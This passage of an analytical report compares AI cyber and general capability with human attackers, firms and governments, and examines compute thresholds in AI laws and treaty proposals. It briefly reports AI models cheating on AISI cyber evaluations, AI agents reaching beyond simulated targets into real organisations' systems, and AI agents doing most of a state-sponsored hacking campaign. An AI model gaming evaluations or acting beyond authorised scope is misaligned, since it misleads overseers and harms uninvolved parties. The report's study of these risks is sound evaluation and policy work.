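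| Model | Company network (32 steps) | Industrial control system (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, first results | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 results | 3 | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 | 3 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good on the company range, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. Completing the industrial range is firmer evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had done it.

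The May results also predate Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best current models can probably do more. Models that anyone can download are not far behind. In July AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, got as far on the company range as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier.

### Which class the results reach

The range is about half a week's work for one expert, and the closest match is OC2, a capable professional working alone. An OC1 operation lasts several days, which would be long enough for an expert, but OC1 assumes someone with limited expertise, who would probably not finish in that time.

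Cost gives a similar answer. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, an attempt would cost at most $1,000, and ten attempts at that cost would use up an OC2 budget of $10,000. This is a rough estimate, because prices vary by model and providers charge less for much of the text a model rereads.

The results are far from OC3, which takes 10,000 hours of labour, 500 times as much as the range. Suppose the best models of spring 2026 had an 80% horizon of 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task. A month of one person's work, about 160 hours, would then be 3.7 doublings away. That would take a year and a half at one doubling every 4.7 months, or two and a half years at one every eight months. Even then the AI would match only one professional working for a month, while an OC3 operation needs ten professionals for several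 months. Running ten copies would close the gap only if they could divide the work.

### What an undefended network leaves out

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain, so the tests cover the later part of an undetected attack.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a defender had a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, independently of the others. An attacker would then go unnoticed through all 32 only 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the attacker completed the steps only 60% of the time, as the newer Mythos Preview did, the chance of finishing unnoticed would be about 12%. If the defender had only a 1% chance of noticing each step, the same attacker would finish unnoticed about 43% of the time.

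Defenders also reduce the value of repeated attempts. A model that succeeds three times in ten has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries, provided that failing has no consequences. If the first failure alerts the victim, who then closes the gap, the model's chance stays near 30%. Patience and restraint are a large part of what separates a state service from a gang, but they bring no advantage on a range without defenders. AISI makes no claim about how its results carry over to defended systems and is adding active defences to its ranges.

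In real-world attacks, it is hard to separate what the AI can do from the help people give it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. People did the rest, possibly with a state's resources.

Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read what a model did as well as count its successes.

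### OpenAI's Critical level

The cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework works differently from RAND's scale. It doesn't refer to any human attacker and measures the model against its targets. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With nobody helping, it can produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems in real use. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to use it.
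- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

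OpenAI based the decision on benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In the expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

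This evidence supports the first condition better than the second. Finding a flaw in a browser is technically hard, but it does not show that a model can plan and carry out a campaign against an organisation. The published examples also cover few systems, so outsiders cannot use them to verify OpenAI's claim of "many". OpenAI qualifies its claim by saying that Astra can do this "with the right tools and access".

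As an example of how people price attacks, RAND mentions a possible estimate of $500,000 to buy or develop one serious flaw in the Chrome browser, which is fifty times an OC2 budget and half an OC3 budget. By this rough measure, Astra's ability to find flaws could be worth more than an OC2 attacker's entire budget. But the longest complete attacks in AISI's published tests are still about as long as an OC2 attacker's easier jobs.

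OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and, in its *Safety overview* (2026), called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities. The restrictions can also interrupt ordinary users' harmless work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

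OpenAI wants its safeguards to cover harmful actions by the model itself as well as by its users. During tests in 2026, AI agents reached beyond their simulated targets into the systems of real companies and public bodies. RAND's classes assume an attacker who has chosen a target, so they include no estimate of how often an AI would attack without instructions.

### Expert at one thing, unreliable at the next

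An AI could reach a state-level standard in hacking and still do worse than an ordinary employee at other work. METR found in 2025 that the tasks AI agents could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer as office workers do than when they worked on software. OpenAI's research agents still needed human help with most of the longer tasks they completed, while most employees can finish a half-day task without help.

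One probable reason is that it is quickly clear whether an attack on software worked, so a model can keep trying, both in training and in use. AISI found that performance on its ranges kept rising up to 100 million tokens per attempt. More attempts help much less when the task is to write a report for a manager, because nobody can check its quality automatically.

The same unevenness exists inside cyber operations. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human sources, such as employees who let secrets slip in conversation, and RAND's two highest classes include specialists in gathering information from people. An AI that found flaws better than any government's programmers would match one department of an OC5 operation, but not necessarily the others.

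However, an attacker may not need the other departments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found that even OC1 attackers can exploit some weaknesses, mainly because victims make mistakes. An AI that is excellent at finding flaws endangers a hospital that runs old software, even if it could not manage the hospital's appointments. Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence would not count such an AI, and a general test that averaged hacking with thirty kinds of office work might rank it below a competent clerk.

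## Laws and treaty proposals that use a compute figure instead

Most lawmakers' rules for AI apply once a model's training compute passes a fixed figure, and do not require the model to outperform an expert, a firm or a government.

Laws and treaty proposals use compute mainly because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will take before it begins, while a comparison with people needs a finished model. If a company plans to use 100,000 H100 chips for 39 days, and each works at 30% of its rated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the run will use about 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator can calculate this from the company's plans and check it afterwards against records of the chips' use. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's proposed treaty, would rather limit what models can do, but they use compute as "an available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

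Counting operations has other practical advantages. Hooker (2024) criticizes the method in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, but grants that the count is the same on any hardware and that the few cloud companies that host most AI work could estimate it. A number also leaves less room for argument than a word such as "superhuman". Scher and colleagues compare their limits with the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons without having to agree on what made a warhead too dangerous.

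### The figures and what they trigger

| Rule | Training compute | What happens above the figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the federal government |
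| California's SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information and report incidents, and must also publish a safety framework if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | 10²⁶ | The developer would have to submit the model for federal testing before release |
| Sanders–Casar bill (proposed) | 10²⁵, adjusted every year | Nobody could train, modify or newly release such a model until a new federal department had set safety rules |

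None of these figures comes from a comparison with people. Hooker (2024) found that neither the European nor the American rule justified choosing its number over a larger or smaller one.

The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the European one of 10²⁵, and this gap affects which companies the rules cover. At $2.50 per chip-hour and 30% of full speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $23 million and a run of 10²⁶ about $230 million. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10²⁵. Hooker wrote in July 2024 that no model in use had reached 10²⁶. The European threshold is also more flexible, because a developer may argue that a model above it does not deserve the label, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below it.

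California also tests the firm's size by its revenue, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise applies to large developers. These tests spare small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that has raised a billion dollars and sells nothing could pay for several training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and in California it would face only the lighter duties.

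The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, instead bases its obligations on what a system can do, and would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The scale of the required audits would depend on the company's revenue and resources (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

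None of the federal bills had become law by mid-November 2026. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences before a model's release. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to press for rules on frontier models, but warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the rules' scope and timing uncertain.

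### Miotti's cap at 10²⁴ FLOP

Most of these rules require disclosure or testing, but some people who fear human extinction from AI want training above a set amount of compute to be illegal almost everywhere. They also describe the AI they fear, so we can check whether the compute limit follows from that description.

*Taking control* (Miotti 2025), a set of recommendations for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, proposes a worldwide limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about the compute used for ChatGPT. Only a single international laboratory could exceed it. Developers would have to prove in advance that any model above a lower "danger threshold" was safe, but Miotti gives no number for that threshold.

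He prefers compute to the ability tests in company safety frameworks because those tests rely on a complete list of dangerous abilities, which nobody has. He also objects that they let a company continue until someone shows its model is dangerous, whereas a nuclear operator has to show that a reactor is safe.

Miotti offers several reasons for the number itself:

- The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1998 that computers would match the processing power of the human brain at some point in the 2020s.
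- GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, the 88th on the law school admission test and the 99th on the verbal part of the SAT.
- Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Dario Amodei thought human-level AI could arrive within two or three years.
- Algorithms keep improving, so a given amount of compute produces ever more capable models.
- The vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

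The first two reasons compare AI with individuals (a single brain and exam candidates), although Miotti fears "godlike" AI that nobody can control. Neither reason leads to 10²⁴. Moravec's prediction concerns how fast a computer works, while the cap limits the total number of operations. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain could connect the two, since at that rate a brain would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

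10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years

On that view, the cap allows a model roughly as much computation as a person's brain performs in its first 32 years. Miotti does not make this argument, and it would not settle the number, because Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a total anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. There is also no reason to expect a machine to learn exactly as efficiently as a brain. The exam results are better evidence, but GPT-4 probably took more than ten times as much compute as the cap allows, so the results support a limit somewhere below GPT-4, and 10²⁴ is only one candidate.

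### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues choose the same number for different reasons. Their draft treaty defines ASI as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition measures the AI against all of humanity as an opponent, whereas the one in the paper's introduction requires it to be better than humans at every cognitive task.

The treaty has three limits on training:

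- **10²⁴ FLOP.** Governments would ban any larger run. In August 2025 models near the best available took slightly more, with DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues expect models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and want a margin for better ones.
- **10²³ FLOP of further training for models that already exist.** By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴, and anyone could download many of them. No treaty could stop people using those models, but it could stop them making large changes.
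- **10²² FLOP.** Above this figure, developers would have to report a run beforehand, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Models of this size have so far seemed harmless.

The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lowest threshold, 10²² FLOP, so a hobbyist would not cross it by accident. Someone evading the rules with the same hardware would need about two years to reach the highest, 10²⁴ FLOP.

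These reasons are based on models that people already use without disaster, not on the AI that could destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they call their numbers best guesses. The draft deals with this uncertainty through a legal presumption that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build ASI.

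The treaty would let owners keep running older models. That was easier to defend in 2025 than after September 2026, when OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for hacking. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments will also have to control the compute used to run models. They expect those controls to be more intrusive.

### Aguirre's two caps

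Aguirre proposes a much higher limit on training, 10²⁷ FLOP, but adds a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on running compute. The appendices to *Keep the Future Human* explain how to count both. Training compute includes preparing the data and fine-tuning, and if a model learns from another model's output, the other model's total is added to its own. For example, a small model that uses 10²⁴ FLOP to learn from the output of a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This would stop a developer from evading the limit by copying a large model's abilities into a small one.

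Enforcement would rely on the chips. Any cluster with fast interconnects and a capacity of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep running.

Aguirre's compute caps are outright bans meant to prevent superintelligence, which he measures against the combined expertise of humanity. He set the training cap above what any model had used when he wrote, rather than deriving it from that comparison, and expects governments to change it as they learn more. He concedes that such caps are blunt and would probably not stop a dangerous AGI. For AGI he relies on his heaviest regulation, which is strict legal liability and approval in advance for systems that combine autonomy, generality and "strong intelligence", meaning that they match individual human experts at the tasks they do best.

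The running cap is the only one of these limits that directly restricts how many copies can work together, since copies that feed one another's answers count as one system. The size of the team it allows is very uncertain. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would support 100,000 human equivalents, five times the 20,000 experts in the example for Google DeepMind's definition. At the 10¹⁴ that Karnofsky assumes, it would support a million. But Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 needed about 10²⁰ FLOP/s to solve visual puzzles at a human's pace, and at that rate the cap would support only one.

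| Proposal | Ban on training above | Cost of a run that size | Whom the feared AI surpasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.3 million | Individuals, in the reasons he gives |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.3 million | Humanity, as an opponent |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | $2.3 billion | Human experts combined |

Scher et al. and Aguirre both want to prevent an AI that could overpower humanity, but their compute caps differ by a factor of 1,000, mostly because the caps have different purposes. The MIRI treaty proposed by Scher et al. is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, so its cap needs a wide margin. Aguirre's cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, and other rules in the proposal cover less capable systems.

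### Bills that define superintelligence in words

Two American bills combine a compute figure with a definition of artificial superintelligence. The older is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

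Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, describes the bill's "artificial superintelligence" as AI capable of long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. "Superhuman" could mean better than a typical person, the best expert or a group. It most naturally suggests a comparison with individuals, since people seldom call a company superhuman for building an aircraft.

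The ambiguity does limited harm in this bill because the compute figure decides which models are tested. The bill also gives testers something more definite to look for by listing the events that should worry the government, including loss of control, scheming by the AI, an adversary using it as a weapon, and threats to critical infrastructure. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by a member of its technical governance team, praises the bill as groundwork for preventing catastrophe and finds only a few small faults.

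Words matter far more in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Its pause on models above 10²⁵ FLOP is temporary, but its ban on superintelligence is permanent. Their definition changed within three weeks:

| Date | First condition | Alternative condition |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance | Can dominate humans, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" |
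| Bill, 23–24 September | Surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields | Can destroy or disempower humanity |

The first row follows WLRN's account and the second follows The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The change made both conditions stricter. An AI that only matches people no longer qualifies, and the bill's alternative condition now compares AI with all of humanity, whereas the summary had included a single government. Since a coup can succeed with the help of a few battalions, the earlier wording could have covered a much weaker AI.

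Meeting either condition is enough, so the one that is easier to meet will usually decide a case. Models already on sale arguably surpass "human cognitive abilities" in most fields if the phrase means those of a median adult, but not if it means those of the best expert in each field. The alternative condition would matter mainly for a specialised AI, such as one that could design a devastating virus but did worse than people at most other work.

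The choice between a compute figure and a capability definition could affect who goes to prison, since reckless breaches of certain provisions carry up to 20 years, according to The Standard. Aguirre and a prosecutor might disagree by several generations of models about when AI reaches expert-level ability. An engineer can find out whether a training run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, but not whether the resulting model will surpass humans across most fields. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in the Congress that received it.

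### Small runs and capable models

Hooker's main objection is that compute predicts risk poorly. She points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, as Aya 23 8B does BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons mostly set newer small models against older large ones. They show that a given compute figure becomes less informative each year, but size still helps in comparing models of the same date. When a developer trains a small model and a large one with the same methods, the large one is usually more capable, which is why companies keep paying for larger runs.

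Her second point is harder to answer. Developers can improve a model after training by letting it reason at length, search for documents or use other software, none of which adds to its training compute. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques bring five- to twentyfold gains. If those gains are equivalent to the same increase in training compute, a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained on up to 2 × 10²⁶, which is above California's threshold. Two models with the same training compute also fall under the same rules even if only one has had safety training.

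The 2023 order's compute threshold for biological models can cover models that pose no new danger and miss ones that do. Soon after the government set it at 10²³ FLOP, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, apparently without posing any new danger. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold, and that similar tools could play a part in developing biological weapons.

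Pilz and colleagues also explain that a fixed compute figure goes out of date because chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, which lowers the cost of reaching a given performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more developers can match existing abilities, and those who spend the most can reach new ones.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. Cheaper chips lead developers to train more ordinary models above it, and better algorithms let them train dangerous models below it. Suppose a harmful ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and later algorithms need only a quarter as much compute. A second developer could then produce the same ability with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below California's. Scher and colleagues would ban much research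 on algorithms because, at recent rates of progress, their compute limit would otherwise soon permit models far more capable than those of 2025.

The analysis by Pilz and colleagues also gives the best reason to keep a compute threshold. Large investors usually reach a new ability first, so a rule that covers the largest training runs will probably cover the first model to have it. Governments then have some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. That time may be short if the first developer releases its model for anyone to download, and preparation helps little where attack is much easier than defence.

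### Copies

Training compute is a poor predictor of how many copies of a model will run. OpenAI's computing power grew seventeenfold over 2024 and 2025, so it could have run about seventeen times as many copies of an old model without triggering any of the rules above.

The compute figure sets a rough minimum on how many copies of a model its original developer can run. By Karnofsky's arithmetic, the compute used in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would support about 32,000 copies for a year. But the developer can buy more chips, and a thief or customer who obtains the model can run as many copies as their chips allow.

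Hooker makes the related complaint that when a system is built from several models, regulators have not explained whether to add up the training compute of all the parts or judge each one alone, although agents that use tools and work together can do more than any one of them. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved hundreds of agents, but a training threshold would have treated the underlying model the same way if only one had taken part.

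### A figure as a first filter

Heim and Koessler answer much of this criticism by proposing a narrower use for compute thresholds. They think a threshold should identify models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself determine what safeguards a model needs. A crude filter is acceptable if it is easy to apply and a more accurate assessment follows.

Suppose that developers release 100 models in a year, three of which could help cause a catastrophe. Ten exceed the compute figure, including two of the three. If the law requires testing above that figure, a regulator examines ten models instead of 100, finds two dangerous ones and wastes effort on eight harmless ones. A ban above the same figure would block those eight harmless models as well. Neither rule covers the third dangerous model unless the law has another way to reach it, such as the European Commission's power to designate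 smaller models.

This reply works for the European, Californian and Hawley–Blumenthal rules, but not for the caps of Miotti, Scher and Aguirre or the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, because those prohibit models without a second stage that assesses what they can do. Scher and colleagues defend their cap by arguing that setting it too low would deprive the world of some useful AI, while setting it too high could kill everyone, so they accept a great many needless prohibitions. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely will reject that tradeoff, and a better estimate of the compute needed for superintelligence would not settle the disagreement.

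Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk. A percentile would keep the regulator's workload steady as training runs get larger. But a rule that always examines the top 5% would examine five models out of 100 whether none or forty of them were dangerous. An index that included direct tests of dangerous abilities would avoid this, though the regulator couldn't run those tests until somebody had trained the model.

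## How much compute growth each definition implies

To judge how close AI is to rivalling a company or a government, a regulator needs to estimate how many human equivalents a developer can run now, how fast that number is growing and how many people the comparison group contains. A figure such as 10²⁵ FLOP is not enough to work this out.

Suppose that a developer can run *C* human equivalents today and that the number multiplies by *g* every year. After *T* years it can run *C* × *g*ᵀ of them, so it draws level with a group of *N* people after

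*T* = log(*N* ÷ *C*) ÷ log(*g*) years

If compute grows tenfold a year, each missing factor of ten takes one year. If the developer can run 100,000 human equivalents and the group has 2 million people, the ratio is 20, its base-10 logarithm is 1.3 and the wait is 1.3 years. The formula counts workers and assumes each copy is as good as the expert it replaces. Current models mostly aren't, so the waits below are minimums.

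### How fast compute grows

Google DeepMind's growth rate combines three trends from the past decade. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be cautious, noting that 10 is at the low end of published estimates. Without the algorithmic gains, the growth rate is 3.75-fold a year.

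Epoch AI's estimates of hardware growth fall on both sides of 3.75. According to its *AI chip production*, the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock of chips will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year, because recent sales make up most of the stock.

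The leading laboratories' compute is growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in a November 2026 item that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a dollar also buys 30% more compute each year, Anthropic's compute is growing about 5.2-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3.9-fold.

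Estimates of algorithmic progress differ much more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Its 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Eli Lifland's best guess, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, is 6.3-fold a year, which makes about 28-fold when multiplied by 4.5-fold growth in compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute that any developer has needed to match a level of ability, so its higher figure measures how fast followers catch up with the leader. The leader's own progress may be much slower.

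The algorithmic gains that increase the number of copies are those that make a finished model cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates these gains at about threefold a year, using only open models to limit the effect of competition on prices and dividing out the falling cost of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a fixed model, leaving out such gains, grows 3.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly tenfold growth a year, the same as Google DeepMind's figure.

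The rate of 10 therefore applies if all gains from algorithms go into running more copies, and the rate of 3.75 applies if none do, either because algorithms stop improving or because developers use the gains to make each copy more capable. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the tenfold gap between the European and Californian legal thresholds takes 1.4 years to cross.

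### The wait for each group

The table starts from the two counts of OpenAI's digital workers that Denain and colleagues published in October 2025, about 100,000 by the brain-based method and 7 million by the text-based one. It applies both growth rates to each count. The firm and government sizes are illustrative, and the 50 million figure comes from Amodei's "country of geniuses".

| Comparison group | 100,000 at start, ×10 a year | 100,000 at start, ×3.75 a year | 7 million at start, ×10 a year | 7 million at start, ×3.75 a year |
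|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm of 30,000 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Government of 2 million | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | Passed | Passed |
| Country of 50 million | 2.7 years | 4.7 years | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Humanity, 8 billion | 4.9 years | 8.5 years | 3.1 years | 5.3 years |

The waits start in October 2025. On the lower count, a single company would match the headcount of a large government between early 2027 and early 2028, and the headcount of humanity between 2030 and 2034.

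The two counts differ by a factor of 70, which moves the date by 1.8 years at the faster rate and 3.2 years at the slower one. The definition of a threshold can matter about as much. Amodei's wording allows anywhere from 10 million to 500 million human equivalents, a fiftyfold range that moves the date by 1.7 or 3.0 years at the same two rates.

Every column in the top row puts the firm threshold in the past. On either count, OpenAI has been able to run more than 30,000 human equivalents since at least 2025, yet it still employs thousands of people and has not outperformed a large company at most of what a large company does. Running that many human equivalents is evidently not enough to rival a firm.

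### The same calculation with newer inputs

OpenAI has many more chips now than when Denain and colleagues made their estimate. The counts are about 210,000 and 13 million for the chips it had in December 2025. If its computing power quadrupled during 2026, as Epoch AI expected, the counts would reach about 840,000 and 52 million by the end of the year, without any gain from better algorithms.

The fast rate in the next table is 12, which is fourfold growth in a leading laboratory's computing power multiplied by threefold gains in running efficiency. The slow rate is 2.5, which is the recent growth in worldwide chip sales and assumes no algorithmic gains. The waits in the table are counted from December 2026.

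| Comparison group | 840,000 at start, ×12 a year | 840,000 at start, ×2.5 a year | 52 million at start, ×12 a year | 52 million at start, ×2.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government of 2 million | 0.3 years | 0.9 years | Passed | Passed |
| Country of 50 million | 1.6 years | 4.5 years | Just passed | Just passed |
| Humanity, 8 billion | 3.7 years | 10 years | 2.0 years | 5.5 years |

By the text-based count, one company may already have enough chips to run as many human equivalents as Amodei's "country of geniuses" would contain. These human equivalents are not geniuses, though, and most of the chips are used to serve customers.

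Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides a different kind of check. It estimates how much text the world's newest generation of Nvidia chips, which made up about 40% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce by running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The estimate depends heavily on the amount of input. With 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000, as in long agentic work, they could produce only 500 million.

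Five hundred million tokens a second is 43 trillion a day. GPT-5 uses 800,000 to 8 million tokens on a day's work of eight one-hour software tasks, so this would supply 5 million to 54 million digital workers worldwide. With short requests, the same chips would supply 216 million to 2.2 billion. A worker who has to remember a long project therefore needs up to forty times as much compute as one who answers short questions. Most of what firms and governments do is closer to the long project, which is a reason to trust the lower counts. 01.me's count of 6.8 million workers worldwide is also near the bottom of the range.

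Customers also compete for the chips. Epoch AI finds that token use is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens is growing 3.4-fold, though its demand figures are rough proxies. A developer that wanted to run 50 million copies on one project would have to take chips away from paying users, and would probably do so only for something it considered extremely valuable, such as research on its next model.

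### The teamwork penalty

The tables treat 2 million workers as twice as useful as 1 million. In most joint work the second million adds less, because people duplicate each other's efforts, wait for each other and spend time explaining things. A common way to write this is

output = (group size)^λ

where λ is a number that is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no loss. At λ = 0.5, four times as many workers produce only twice as much. To multiply output by ten, a group has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/λ), which is 10 at λ = 1, about 22 at λ = 0.75 and 100 at λ = 0.5.

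Google DeepMind's definition of ASI requires the AI to beat tens of thousands of experts in about a tenth of their time. If there are 30,000 experts, AI copies that are equally good and work at human speed must together produce ten times as much per year as the experts do.

| λ | Copies needed | Wait from 100,000, ×10 a year | Wait from 100,000, ×3.75 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |
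| 0.75 | 650,000 | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.5 | 3 million | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.3 | 65 million | 2.8 years | 4.9 years |

In the first table, the threshold for a firm had already been passed in every column, but here it is up to five years away. A developer that starts with 7 million copies already has enough in the first three rows and needs another one to two years in the last.

Running copies faster avoids the coordination penalty, because 30,000 copies that each think ten times as fast as a person need no more coordination than 30,000 people. But at 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI takes as the minimum users will accept, GPT-5 takes between 48 minutes and eight hours to produce the tokens it uses on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that speed, a copy is at best slightly faster than a person and may be much slower.

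An owner can use extra hardware to run copies faster instead of running more of them. In Dean's example, a copy that runs 30 times as fast takes 440 times as much hardware. Getting the same speed-up by running more copies takes 30^(1/λ) times as many, which is 93 times at λ = 0.75 and 900 times at λ = 0.5. Faster copies therefore need less hardware only if λ is below about 0.56.

### When a group competes with a group

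The penalty matters less when the aim is only to match a group of people, because it applies to them too. If *N* copies compete with *M* people and both sides have the same λ, the copies win whenever *N* exceeds *M*, whatever λ is, because *N*^λ then exceeds *M*^λ. In that case, the government row of the first table needs no correction. DeepMind's definition needs one because it requires ten times the pace.

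The cancellation fails if people and AI copies don't cooperate equally well. To match *M* people whose exponent is λₕ, copies with an exponent of λₐ must number *M*^(λₕ/λₐ). For a government of 2 million, if people have an exponent of 0.8 and AI copies one of 0.6, about 250 million copies are needed, which adds 2.1 years at tenfold growth a year. If the exponents are swapped, 53,000 copies are enough. A modest difference in how well each side cooperates can therefore outweigh a very large difference in headcount, and the effect grows with the size of the group.

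The difference could go in either direction, because copies can pass on what they know quickly and completely, but they share blind spots that a varied group of people does not. Most of a government's work consists of thousands of separate jobs, such as processing tax returns and inspecting kitchens, so λ is probably close to 1 there for both copies and people, and headcount is a fair guide. Headcount is a poor guide where everyone works on one connected problem.

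### What is known about λ

Direct measurements of λ are scarce, and the indirect evidence fits almost any value from 0 to 1.

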